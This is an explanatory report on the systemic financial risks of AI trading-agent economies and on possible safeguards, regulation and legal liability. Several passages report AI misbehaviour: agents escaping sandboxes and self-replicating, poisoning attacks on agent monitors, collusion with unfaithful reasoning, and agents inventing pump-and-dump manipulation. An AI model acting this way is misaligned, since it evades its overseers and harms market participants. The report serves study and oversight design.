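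The sixth channel is dependence. A firm that lets agents handle its purchasing and invoicing may lose the staff who knew how to do this work. If the agents stop, payments to workers and suppliers could fail the same day. Shortages would take longer to appear, perhaps a few days at a restaurant and a month at a factory with a month's supply of parts.

### Barriers at the boundary

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could have their own currency, which would partly insulate the human economy. The people and firms that agents work for would buy the currency to give their agents a budget, and could exchange it back under rules and some human oversight. A panic among agents would lower the exchange rate before it affected dollar markets. But people and firms would still own the currency. If a firm held half its savings in agent money and that money fell by 80%, the firm would lose 40%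 of its savings even if it exchanged none of it. A separate currency would also do little to protect shared computing, or firms whose agents have stopped working.

Another proposal is to divide the agent economy into smaller markets. *Virtual Agent Economies* discusses local markets for particular resources and communities. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues describe nested sub-markets separated by firewalls, where requests must pass through a slow, monitored gateway. They designed the firewalls mainly to stop agents from combining their abilities too quickly, so using them against financial contagion extends their idea. If the economy were divided into ten equal markets with separate money and suppliers, the failure of one would directly affect a tenth of the economy, but if the agents in all ten ran on the same model, a flaw in it could still make every market fail at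 once.

A person could also approve each transfer out of the agent economy. At two minutes each, one reviewer could check 240 transfers in an eight-hour day, so a million transfers a day would need about 4,200 reviewers. Checking only large transfers would reduce the work, but agents could split large sums into small ones. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

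#### A limit of 5% a day

Exchange limits need less judgement than human review. Suppose an agent currency has 10 billion credits outstanding, each redeemable for $1. The issuer holds $1 billion in cash and $9 billion in short-term government bills, and every holder tries to redeem at once. Without a limit, the issuer has to sell all the bills immediately, perhaps in a falling market. If holders can redeem only 5% of the original total each day, the issuer pays out $500 million a day, and redeeming everything takes at least 20 days. The cash covers the first two days. If the bills mature evenly over the next 18 days, they cover the remaining payments, and the issuer doesn't have to sell any.

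The limit protects people outside the agent economy from a sudden $9 billion sale. It also gives a regulator almost three weeks to find out whether the currency is sound, though the holders bear the cost of the delay.

A caterer with 40,000 credits might owe $12,000 in wages on the fifth day. If every holder can redeem the same share each day, the caterer gets $2,000 a day and has only $10,000 by then, despite owning credits worth more than three times the wage bill. If the issuer instead pays in order of arrival, the fastest agents may take each day's $500 million within a second, and the caterer could wait until day 20 to be paid.

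The rule matters even more if the reserves have lost value. If they are worth only $8 billion, they run out after 16 days. When payment is in order of arrival, holders of 8 billion credits are paid in full and the rest get nothing, so holders still gain by redeeming early despite the limit. With equal shares, everyone who redeems each day gets 80 cents per credit, and there is no advantage to being first.

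### TerraUSD in 2022

In May 2022 TerraUSD was the third-largest stablecoin, worth more than $18 billion. More than a hundred lending, insurance and trading services reportedly used it on the Terra blockchain, a digital ledger that many computers maintain together. Holders could exchange each coin for a dollar's worth of a related token, Luna, so TerraUSD's price depended on continued demand for Luna. On 9 May, TerraUSD fell well below a dollar, and within days it was almost worthless. *ASRI* (2026), which proposes a risk index for crypto markets, cites an estimate that the collapse wiped out $40 billion within 72 hours.

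The damage spread widely within crypto. Tether, the largest stablecoin, briefly fell to 94 cents on 11 May, and its total value shrank from about $83 billion to $74 billion by 18 May, according to FSOC. Three Arrows Capital, a crypto investment firm, lost heavily on Luna. At least nine crypto platforms restricted withdrawals that summer, and two of them, Celsius and Voyager Digital, filed for bankruptcy. Research that *ASRI* cites traces the November failure of FTX, a large crypto exchange, to the same collapse, so the losses may have taken six months to spread through the chain of lending and investment.

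Ordinary finance suffered much less. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2023), in *Crypto shocks and retail losses*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, found that crypto lost more than $450 billion in May and June. They reasoned that if these losses had spilled over, share prices should have fallen further in countries where more people used crypto apps. They found at best a weak relationship between app use and share prices over the following seven days. This method would miss an effect that hit all countries equally or took longer than a week, but FSOC also reported that ordinary American markets kept functioning.

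Ordinary savers may still have been hurt. Investors with more than 1,000 bitcoin reduced their holdings in the days after the collapse, while small investors bought. Cornelli and colleagues infer that the larger investors sold before the steepest price falls.

FSOC says the damage stayed inside crypto partly because crypto was small and had few connections to ordinary finance. Rappoport, Scotti and colleagues (2022) add that crypto provided few services to anyone outside it. TerraUSD also had few ordinary assets behind it that anyone would have had to sell. A related foundation had reportedly acquired $3.5 billion of reserves, but held them in Bitcoin.

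These conditions are a poor guide to an economy of agents. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (2025), a literature review, finds that crypto had minimal links with banks as late as mid-2022 but has since become much more connected to traditional finance. More importantly, agents are useful because they do things for people outside their own markets. TerraUSD's collapse shows that a mostly separate economy can fail without bringing down the human economy, but this was partly because the human economy made little use of it.

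The TerraUSD crisis showed up late at the exchange points. At Austrian crypto service providers, the clearest change was a jump in institutions' Bitcoin deposits and withdrawals after 11 May, according to *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026). Traders had begun exploiting TerraUSD's weaknesses on 5 May, so a supervisor watching only those providers would have noticed the trouble nearly a week after it began.

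### USDC in March 2023

USDC lost its one-dollar price because of a failure outside crypto markets. Circle, its issuer, had $3.3 billion of USDC's reserves, about 8%, in Silicon Valley Bank when regulators closed it on Friday 10 March. *In the Shadow of Bank Runs*, a Federal Reserve research note (Du, Sonawane and Watsky, 2025), traces what followed hour by hour. Holders redeemed heavily on Friday, even before Circle announced at about 10 p.m. that it couldn't withdraw the money. Redemptions then almost stopped until banks reopened on Monday. Over the weekend, holders sold USDC on exchanges instead, and the price fell to 86 cents.

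The price fell further than the bank's failure alone could justify. Even if Circle had lost all its money at Silicon Valley Bank, its other reserves would still have backed each USDC with about 92 cents. Some sellers presumably feared for those reserves too, or needed money before Monday. Du and colleagues conclude that suspending redemptions cannot stop a run on a token that people can sell elsewhere. A daily limit has the same weakness. The caterer who was $2,000 short could still raise the money, but only by selling about 2,326 credits at 86 cents each.

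Traders also reached a real daily limit that weekend. Dai, a stablecoin backed by other cryptocurrencies, had an automatic facility that exchanged USDC for Dai one for one, up to 950 million USDC a day. As confidence in USDC fell, traders put about 1 billion USDC into the facility on both Friday and Saturday, and exchanges' automatic price searches sent more sellers there. While the facility was open, the two prices fell together. After it reached its limit and closed on Saturday, USDC fell further than Dai. When it reopened, the prices converged. The limit therefore separated the two currencies' prices, but it was too high to keep Dai at a dollar.

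MakerDAO, the organisation behind Dai, voted on Saturday to cut the limit to 250 million and charge a 1% fee. The vote took just over two hours, but MakerDAO's rules required a 48-hour delay, so the change took effect on Monday, after most of the turmoil was over. If the lower limit had applied on both days, no more than 500 million USDC could have entered, about a quarter of the actual amount.

Two similar facilities spread the trouble to smaller stablecoins with no direct connection to the bank or to USDC. For example, traders bought cheap Dai and exchanged it at face value for USDP. They withdrew more than half of all USDP in existence, and its price fell to about 91 cents.

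The panic ended because US authorities announced on Sunday evening that they would protect all of the bank's depositors. Without that rescue, Du and colleagues write, Circle might have had to sell government bonds in the middle of a banking crisis. The bank's trouble would then have spread through a stablecoin back into ordinary finance. Holding an agent currency's reserves in banks and bonds would likewise expose it to outside crises, but without outside reserves it would depend on confidence alone, as TerraUSD did.

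### Agents that hold their own cryptocurrency

Controls at the exchange point work only if agents or their principals eventually need ordinary money. The survey by Allen and colleagues, released in June 2026 by the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, an academic consortium (University of Bern, *Crypto x AI, AI x CRYPTO*, 2026), considers agents that may not need it. Anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without identification, and blockchain payments are final. Financial regulation applies mainly to businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, so agents that pay each other directly may never deal with a regulated firm.

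The main concern is an "unstoppable autonomous agent", one that nobody can shut down and that may control a wallet, online accounts and other tools. Somebody could build such an agent on purpose, or an ordinary service agent could escape its sandbox and copy itself. Xu hopes for agents with much the same independence, which would earn cryptocurrency and use it to pay for their own computers and electricity without human help.

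Allen and colleagues say that existing models can make working copies of themselves on the same machine but cannot yet copy themselves onto outside computers. In tests, models failed to complete the whole process and struggled especially with identity checks. Those tests date from 2025, so they may underestimate newer models. In 2026, AI companies disclosed cases of agents leaving their test environments, so nobody can assume that technical separation will hold.

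The survey recommends limits that apply before an agent does any harm, since a bad reputation comes only afterward and can't reverse a final payment. A blockchain could cap an agent's spending and number of transactions, and suspend the agent if its spending suddenly becomes abnormal. But one person with a thousand wallets, each capped at $100 a day, could still spend $100,000 a day. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues for tying agents to identifiable principals as well as limiting their wallets, which would close this loophole if every wallet had to comply.

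The stablecoin issuers Circle and Tether can also freeze tokens, and they do so when sanctions authorities ask. A freeze could stop an agent from spending its stablecoins even if it never exchanges them for dollars, but it would not affect any Bitcoin the agent holds.

Allen and colleagues also worry about failures that hit many agents at once, since prompts that defeat one model's safeguards often work on others. They ask whether agent economies should reward diverse objectives to limit contagion.

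For now, AI and cryptocurrency are only beginning to combine in useful ways, according to the survey, and cryptocurrency still has to prove that it serves agents better than ordinary payment systems. Many supposed trading agents may not trade by themselves at all. A separate IC3 paper surveyed more than 1,900 projects and found no clear evidence of autonomous trading on most AI-agent crypto platforms, although their tokens were together worth over $3 billion, according to an article on a crypto news site, The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence…*

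### Why competition opens the boundary

Restrictions that contain losses also block useful trade. Xu gives the example of an agent that pays $0.001 for a single answer from another model. Asking a person to approve the payment would cost far more than the answer, and a typical minimum card fee of 30 cents would be 300 times the price. A compromise would be to let agents make small payments to each other freely and limit only the total that leaves the agent economy, though agents would still find it harder to deal with people and ordinary businesses.

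Competition makes this compromise hard to maintain. Suppose 20 firms each run an agent market. Fully opening a market earns its owner an extra $10 million a year but adds $30 million a year to the expected cost of a crisis, which all 20 firms share equally. A firm that opens its market gains $10 million and bears only $1.5 million of the cost it adds, so each firm is better off opening, whatever the others do. But if all 20 open, each gains $10 million and bears $30 million in expected costs, leaving it $20 million a year worse off than if none had. If the public bore part of the cost, each firm would have even more reason to open.

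*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar gap between private and public interests. Firms benefit from letting agents act quickly, while others bear much of the risk from unverified actions. Tomašev and colleagues add that safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. They propose safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, and fees for actions that add to systemic risk. But they concede that it is not always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance.

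Coordination may be easiest among stablecoin issuers, because Tether and USDC account for more than 80% of the industry's assets. A regulator could impose a daily redemption limit on two companies far more easily than it could persuade thousands of retailers to restrict agents. The limit would also have to cover smaller issuers. Otherwise, holders who wanted quick access to their dollars would have a reason to switch to a token without a limit.

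## Supervising markets that move faster than people

A daily limit on redemptions gives a regulator weeks to examine an agent currency, but a trade between two agents can finish in a fraction of a second. If a person had to approve every trade, and each review took 30 seconds, a market with 1,000 trades a second would need 30,000 reviewers (1,000 × 30) working at any moment. Filling those posts around the clock with staff who work 40 hours a week would take about 126,000 employees.

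Even with enough staff, each order would wait half a minute, and the price might have moved by then. Each reviewer would also see 960 trades in an eight-hour shift, nearly all of them harmless, and would probably start approving them out of habit.

People can be too slow even when they only have to stop a machine. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of unintended orders over about 45 minutes before staff shut it down. The firm lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them because the firm had not set them up as alarms.

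### Three tiers of oversight

Tomašev and colleagues want software to do nearly all the watching, so that people can concentrate on the few cases that need them. Their design in *Virtual Agent Economies* has three tiers:

1. Automated monitors watch the market in real time. They enforce basic rules and flag anything that suggests fraud, manipulation or systemic risk.
2. Automated adjudicators take over the flagged cases. They can place a temporary hold on a transaction or an account while they gather the relevant records.
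3. Human experts review only the most complex, unfamiliar or high-stakes cases.

The paper's closing recommendations merge the first two tiers, so the exact number of tiers matters less than having software that can stop a trade at once and people who judge the hard cases afterwards.

Monitors have to know who is behind each trade. In the DeepMind design, each agent has an identifier linked to a cryptographic key, which it uses to sign its orders. It can also carry credentials, such as a marketplace's signed statement that it has completed its past sales. A buyer's agent can check the signature without knowing the seller, as long as it trusts the marketplace. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, and the law could forbid trade with unregistered agents. But anybody can create the simplest kind of identifier instantly and without registration, so a banned agent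 could return under a new one. A ban works only if the identifier can be traced to a person or firm that cannot change identity so easily.

The design also depends on records that nobody can alter undetected. In a typical system, each entry contains a digital fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If somebody changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next. This reveals later tampering, but not whether the entry was accurate in the first place. If an agent records a purchase of 3,000 shares when the broker delivered 2,800, the ledger will preserve the mistake. For this reason, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* ranks records from brokers and exchanges above an agent's own logs, and ranks the agent's explanation last.

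### One suspicious trade

That survey describes an invented trade that can also show how the tiers might work. On Day 1, an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", reaches the news feed of an agent that trades shares. The agent stores the belief that the outlook for the chip company Nvidia is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and orders 1,000 more on Day 5, stating 90% confidence. The head of the trading desk approves the second order, although the agent's earlier calls at 90% confidence were right only 60% of the time. In the survey's version, a loss on Day 9 prompts the first review.

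Suppose instead that the market has the three tiers. On Day 5, the first tier checks the agent's identity and its limit of 3,000 shares, and the order passes both checks. But the monitor also looks for the headline in the news agency's own feed and doesn't find it, so it flags the order.

The second tier puts the order on hold and searches the records. It traces the order back to the stored belief, and the belief back to the headline. It then searches forward and finds that the Day 3 purchase relied on the same belief. A bond trade on Day 4 did not, so it leaves that trade alone.

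The software could cancel the order by itself if false headlines were a familiar problem. Because they are not, the case goes to a human investigator, who has to find out who altered the headline and whether other agents read it. The investigator calls the news agency, confirms that the headline is false and cancels the order. The client avoids the second purchase but still owns the 2,000 shares from Day 3.

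This works only if the agent has recorded which beliefs each order relied on, and such records are rare. The survey lists five elements a reviewer needs to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link from each order to its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. The most complete of the studies it reviewed recorded three of the five.

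Rerunning the decision may not help much either. In one experiment with more than 4,700 reruns, leading models made the same decision on identical inputs 50–96% of the time. Small models almost always repeated their decisions but were only 20–42% accurate. Tracing a fault through a team of agents is harder still. On a benchmark from outside finance, the best method identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

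### False alarms

Tomašev and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for their design. This is a serious gap because even an accurate monitor could freeze many sound trades. The market with 1,000 trades a second handles 86.4 million a day. If one trade in 100,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful trades and wrongly flags 0.1% of the sound ones would flag about 780 harmful trades and 86,400 sound ones each day. More than 99% of its alarms would be false. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one sound trade in 111,000.

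People could still handle the cases that reached them. If the second tier settled 99% of the alarms, about 870 a day would be left. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 55 people.

The main harm would be to the principals whose trades are on hold. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters to someone buying a kettle, but it could lead to a forced sale for a borrower who needs to add collateral. Monitors that flag unusual behaviour would also raise the most alarms during a crisis, when nearly all trading is unusual. They might then delay buyers whose orders would have steadied the price. Holds that expire after a few seconds unless the second tier finds more evidence would limit this damage, though some harmful trades would get through.

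### Monitors that share the traders' weaknesses

A second monitor helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each monitor misses a share q of harmful trades, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

q² + ρq(1 − q).

If two monitors each miss 10% of problems and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.7, about the same as between forecasts by agents running on one model, both miss 7.3%. The second monitor then catches only about a quarter of what the first one missed. A monitor that runs on the same model as the traders has a similar weakness, because a false headline that deceives a trader may deceive the monitor too.

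Experiments in the survey give little reason to trust language models as monitors. In *ReguSim*, a simulation of trading compliance, the monitors relied partly on agents' names, which revealed their roles. Removing the names lowered the monitors' F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by 8 to 18 points. A simple detector trained on labelled examples did better than the monitors. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, attacks on the risk manager in a team of trading agents reversed its decision on at least 95.5% of the days when an attack was possible. The median loss from a successful attack was zero, so a supervisor who investigates only losses would miss many of these attacks.

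Ordinary software is better suited to rules that somebody can state exactly. In *Authority-Inference Separation*, another experiment in the survey, an agent can only propose a trade. A fixed program checks the agent's identity, permissions and approvals before issuing a single-use token for that exact trade. In tests with 36 unauthorised actions, an agent with direct access accepted all of them, an agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20, and the separated design accepted none. The separated design also let through all eight legitimate trades, but eight is far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Such a program also cannot tell whether an authorised trade is part of a manipulation.

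### Harm that no single firm can see

Suppose four firms each limit their agents to selling $60 million of a share, and the agents at each firm sell $50 million in total. If the market can absorb only $100 million before the price falls steeply, the combined sales of $200 million will cause a steep fall, even though each firm's records contain no breach of the rules.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain why such failures are hard to prevent. An organisation that runs all the agents in a system can stop any of them. Firms that share a marketplace can agree on rules, but no firm can control another's agents. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. As agents cross these boundaries, control moves from the individual firm to shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective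 action.

The survey describes a similar result in simulated lending, where every agent passed its own fairness check but together the agents disadvantaged one group. A supervisor also cannot use agents' stated reasoning to settle whether they collude, because Lee and Park found that the model with the most faithful reasoning still charged more than the competitive price. They also found that the most collusive model wrote openly that it intended to cooperate, but its reasoning was unfaithful.

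A supervisor with trading records from many firms could measure herding directly. In 1992, the economists Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny devised a measure that compares the proportion of traders buying a particular stock with the proportion buying across all stocks. If half of all trades are purchases but 80% of the agents trading Nvidia are buying, the gap is 30 percentage points. The measure then subtracts the average gap that chance would produce, which is about 12 points for ten agents but only about one point for a thousand. A firm with ten agents would therefore struggle to detect herding that is obvious in the whole market's records.

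The survey recommends calculating this measure from agents' live trades, which outsiders can verify when the trades take place on a blockchain. Kohli's fragility index would need only each trading platform's totals.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically halts or limits trading when a set threshold is crossed, without anyone having to identify the agent at fault. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. A separate rule pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band. These halts give investors time to check the news, raise cash and place new orders.

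Programs may need much less time than people to revise their orders during a trading pause. In the flash crash of 2010, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the main index future for five seconds. The price began to recover when trading resumed, though a single episode cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery. Five seconds is too short for most people to reconsider, but programs can cancel orders and enter new ones in that time.

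#### Racing to sell before a halt

Circuit breakers, like limits on withdrawals, can hasten what they are meant to prevent. If many traders sell early to avoid being caught in a halt, the price reaches the threshold sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. In 2001, Lucy Ackert, Bryan Church and Narayanan Jayaraman tested circuit breakers in laboratory markets and found that people traded earlier when a halt seemed likely. The circuit breakers did not bring prices closer to the true value.

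In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour of opening. When trading resumed, they reached the 7% threshold in a minute or two. The thresholds were so close together that sellers had good reason to hurry once the first halt ended. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days.

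The magnet effect does not appear everywhere. The American market reached its 7% threshold on four days in March 2020 but never reached the 13% one. A working group of exchanges and market participants found no significant magnet effect, though it was partly judging its own members' system. In Spain, where a share that reaches its price limit goes into a short auction, David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect in a 2007 study. This suggests that traders rush less when they expect they can trade again soon.

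None of this research involved language-model agents. The magnet effect might well be stronger among them, because they could work out exactly how far the price is from a threshold and sell immediately. A hidden or slightly random threshold would make it harder for agents to time their sales ahead of a halt, but also harder for principals to plan for one.

#### Markets that never close

Many agent markets would be open day and night, so there would be no closing price to measure a fall from. An exchange could compare the current price with the price an hour earlier, but this would miss a slow decline. A price that fell 2% every hour would never trigger a 7% limit, yet would be down by a third after 20 hours. Also comparing the current price with the price a day earlier would catch this.

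A halt at three in the morning also does little to help people who are asleep or whose banks are closed. In October 2025, a cryptocurrency crash that began on a Friday evening in America forced the sale of more than $19 billion of positions held with borrowed money within about a day. No circuit breaker covered the whole market. A single platform could have stopped trading, but its customers could have sold elsewhere, as holders of USDC did when they could no longer redeem it. A market-wide halt would need a common trigger, and some platforms would have to stop trading while their own prices were still normal.

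### Kill switches

A kill switch stops a particular firm or agent instead of the whole market. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one that can cancel all their unfilled orders at once.

Cancelling an agent's orders does not undo its completed trades. Suppose an agent wants to buy $10 million of shares and sell $10 million of index futures to protect against a general fall in prices. If someone shuts it down after the purchase but before the sale, its principal has an unprotected $10 million position. A safe shutdown may therefore need a person or a second program to manage the agent's remaining positions.

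Shutting down every agent that runs on a faulty model would be even riskier. If one provider serves 80% of agents, the shutdown could remove most of the buyers along with the sellers. That may still be better than letting the agents continue, but a shutdown would be safer if agents depended on several providers.

### Rules in force and proposals

Financial regulators have many rules for algorithms and models, but few written with agents in mind. The survey's list of official texts includes these:

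| Text | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU standards for algorithmic trading | In force since 2018 | Kill switches, checks before trades, live monitoring and records |
| US rule on brokers' electronic records | Current version in force since January 2023 | Storage that prevents changes, or an audit trail that can restore altered records |
| UK principles for banks' models | In force since May 2024 | Models that inform business decisions, including AI |
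| US guidance on banks' model risk | In force since April 2026 | Leaves agentic AI out of its scope |
| Canadian guideline on model risk | Published, takes effect in May 2027 | Models, including AI |

The American rule on brokers' records covers the firm's books but does not settle whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning. The EU's AI Act requires firms to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but its list of high-risk uses does not include algorithmic trading.

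#### The Bank of England

In April 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden, 2026). The Bank was already planning to test for herding among AI agents, which could deepen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

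Breeden went further in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). The Bank's frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents, and Breeden thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee all their actions. Breeden asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether markets need safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches in case faulty models cause a collapse. For payments, Breeden listed open questions about how users consent to many transactions at once and how to settle disputes.

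Breeden said only that more sophisticated governance "may be needed", and the speech introduced no rule. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, read it less cautiously, as a signal that AI needs its own regulation. Breeden also noted that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

#### The Financial Stability Board and the European Central Bank

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among large economies, requested comments on 10 June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. Even when final, the board's recommendations bind nobody until national authorities adopt them. In a 2024 report, the board had warned about dependence on a few AI providers, correlated trading, cyberattacks and poorly governed models.

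The European Central Bank has focused on shared providers. In the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026), Vice-President Boris Vujčić warned that relying heavily on a few outside suppliers increases operational risk. The same issue contains *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), that article found that institutions using the same technology can face shared risks even if one uses it to score loans and another to manage a portfolio.

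The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reported in October that Christine Lagarde, the bank's president, thought most current uses of agents involve limited autonomy, but that agents were beginning to take on more discretion in trading strategies. None of these warnings changes what a firm may do. In the United States, Barr's proposed limits on agents' access to bank accounts are not yet rules either.

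### Regulators' trials

Central banks have begun testing trading agents, but only in simulation. On 4 June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched Project Logos with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank (BIS, 2026). Language models act as portfolio managers in an artificial market, and researchers compare their decisions with those of managers that follow simple rules. The BIS also plans to study what makes the agents' decisions correlated, whether the agents amplify stress and which interventions change their behaviour. It announced no findings at the launch.

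A simulation like this could compare circuit breakers under identical conditions, which is impossible in a real crash. It would reveal less about how firms and customers respond when a monitor freezes their money. To study this, Tomašev and colleagues recommend small, supervised trials with real tasks, such as managing a university campus's electricity or sharing water in one farming district. Regulators could then count how often the monitors stop a sound transaction and measure how long its owner waits for someone to release it.

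## Who answers for harm done by trading agents

In the earlier example, four firms each sell $50 million of the same share in a market that can absorb only $100 million. Suppose each firm has one agent, which trades for its clients, and each agent uses a model from a different developer. The price drops from $100 to $60 in ten minutes, then recovers to $95 by evening. A retired nurse, who is not a client of any of the firms, has borrowed money against 500 of these shares. Her broker sells them at $60 to protect the loan. She would have been $17,500 better off if she had kept them until evening.

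No agent disobeyed its instructions, no firm exceeded its $60 million limit, and no model malfunctioned. The nurse could sue the clients, the firms, the developers or the exchange, but under current American law she would probably lose against all of them.

### Users, firms, developers and the exchange

American law treats a program as a tool of the person who uses it, so the clients have to honour their agents' trades. But they don't necessarily owe money to strangers affected by the trades, because selling shares is lawful and the clients did not choose when their agents sold.

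The firms did choose how their agents traded, so the nurse might accuse them of negligence. She would have to show that they owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused her loss. A duty would be difficult to establish, because American courts rarely hold people liable for carelessly causing strangers purely financial loss. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California rejected claims from businesses that had lost income, but suffered no physical damage, after a huge gas leak nearby. Financial harm can spread to an almost unlimited number of people, and some of it is only a transfer, since whoever bought the nurse's shares at $60 gained what she lost. It would be no easier to show that the firms fell short of a duty, because each set a sensible limit and kept to it.

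The nurse could argue that the developers should have expected their models to react alike, given the correlations that Ross and colleagues measured. The developers would answer that selling was reasonable for each client, and that no model had access to the other firms' orders.

The exchange could see all the orders and could have stopped trading, so it was in the best position to prevent the collapse. But American courts generally give stock exchanges immunity when they act as regulators, which includes deciding whether to halt trading. A new marketplace for agents might not have this protection.

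#### Proving the cause

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If any one firm had not sold, the other three would still have sold $150 million, well above what the market could absorb. Each firm can therefore argue that the price would have collapsed anyway, though perhaps not as far. If a court accepted this argument from all four, it would find that nobody caused the collapse.

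American law has an answer to this puzzle for physical harm. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, gives the example of three people who carelessly lean on a parked car and push it over a cliff, when two would have been enough. Each counts as a cause. Courts have also divided damages between defendants. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California allowed a woman who could not tell which company had made a harmful drug to claim damages from its manufacturers according to their market shares. If a court divided the nurse's loss by sales, each firm would owe $4,375.

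Both solutions assume that the defendants did something wrong, so they would help the nurse only if she could also prove fault.

### Contracts made by programs

The nurse cannot easily undo the sale either. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. Other laws govern most share trading, but they also treat completed automatic trades as binding.

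The act protects people who make a mistake when dealing with somebody else's program, such as ordering 11 kettles instead of one. They can cancel if the program gave them no chance to correct the error and they act promptly. It is much less clear whether they could cancel if their own agent made the mistake.

A marketplace that reverses trades can be liable for breach of contract. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, but in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that this broke its contract with the trader who had profited. To decide whether that trader had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. This test works for a program with fixed rules, but it would be hard to apply to a language model, whose developer cannot know in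 advance how it will respond to each situation.

Exchanges can also write rules that let them cancel trades at plainly wrong prices. After the flash crash of 2010, American exchanges cancelled trades at least 60% away from the price just before the crash. The nurse's sale, at 40% below the earlier price, would not have qualified for cancellation.

Contracts also decide whether an agent's owner or the owner's bank bears a loss. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses their AI agents cause.

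### Market manipulation and intent

American rules against market manipulation generally require proof that a trader meant to deceive others or distort the price. The four agents were only trying to sell, so these rules would not help the nurse.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent manipulates a market without being told to. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites an experiment by David Byrd in which agents trained to trade shares developed "pump-and-dump" strategies that nobody had asked for, driving up a price and then selling to the buyers attracted by the rise. The agent's owner may not have intended this, and the law does not recognise the agent as a person who can have intent. An owner who noticed the pattern and let it continue would be easier to prosecute.

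Some rules apply regardless of intent. The European Union can impose administrative penalties for trades that give false signals about a share. American brokers must have controls that stop faulty orders before they reach the market. In 2013 Knight Capital paid $12 million to settle charges that its controls were inadequate, although nobody thought it had meant to send the orders. But neither rule clearly covers four genuine sales that stayed within sensible limits.

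### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products first sold or put into use in the EU after 8 December 2026. Member states must pass it into national law, and some are late. Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Until Austria passes a law, people there generally cannot use the directive to sue a private company.

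Several of its provisions address problems like the nurse's:

- A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. The developer of a defective model inside the agent can also be liable.
- Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with the agent, as well as its ability to keep learning.
- Once a claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.
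- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them. They cannot avoid this through a contract with the claimant.

Even so, the nurse could not recover her $17,500 under the directive. It covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. The European Union says in a recital, an introductory passage explaining the law, that "pure economic loss" does not trigger liability by itself. The manufacturer could owe the nurse compensation if a faulty agent switched off her freezer and spoiled her food, but if the agent lost her savings in a bad trade, she would have to rely on national contract or negligence law. Companies cannot claim under the directive, because it protects only people.

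If the collapse gave the nurse a medically recognised psychological illness and she could show that an agent was defective, she could claim for treatment and lost earnings. She probably could not claim the trading loss, because the loss caused the illness rather than resulting from it.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who supports a new attempt. Lawmakers disagree about whether to revive the rules (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

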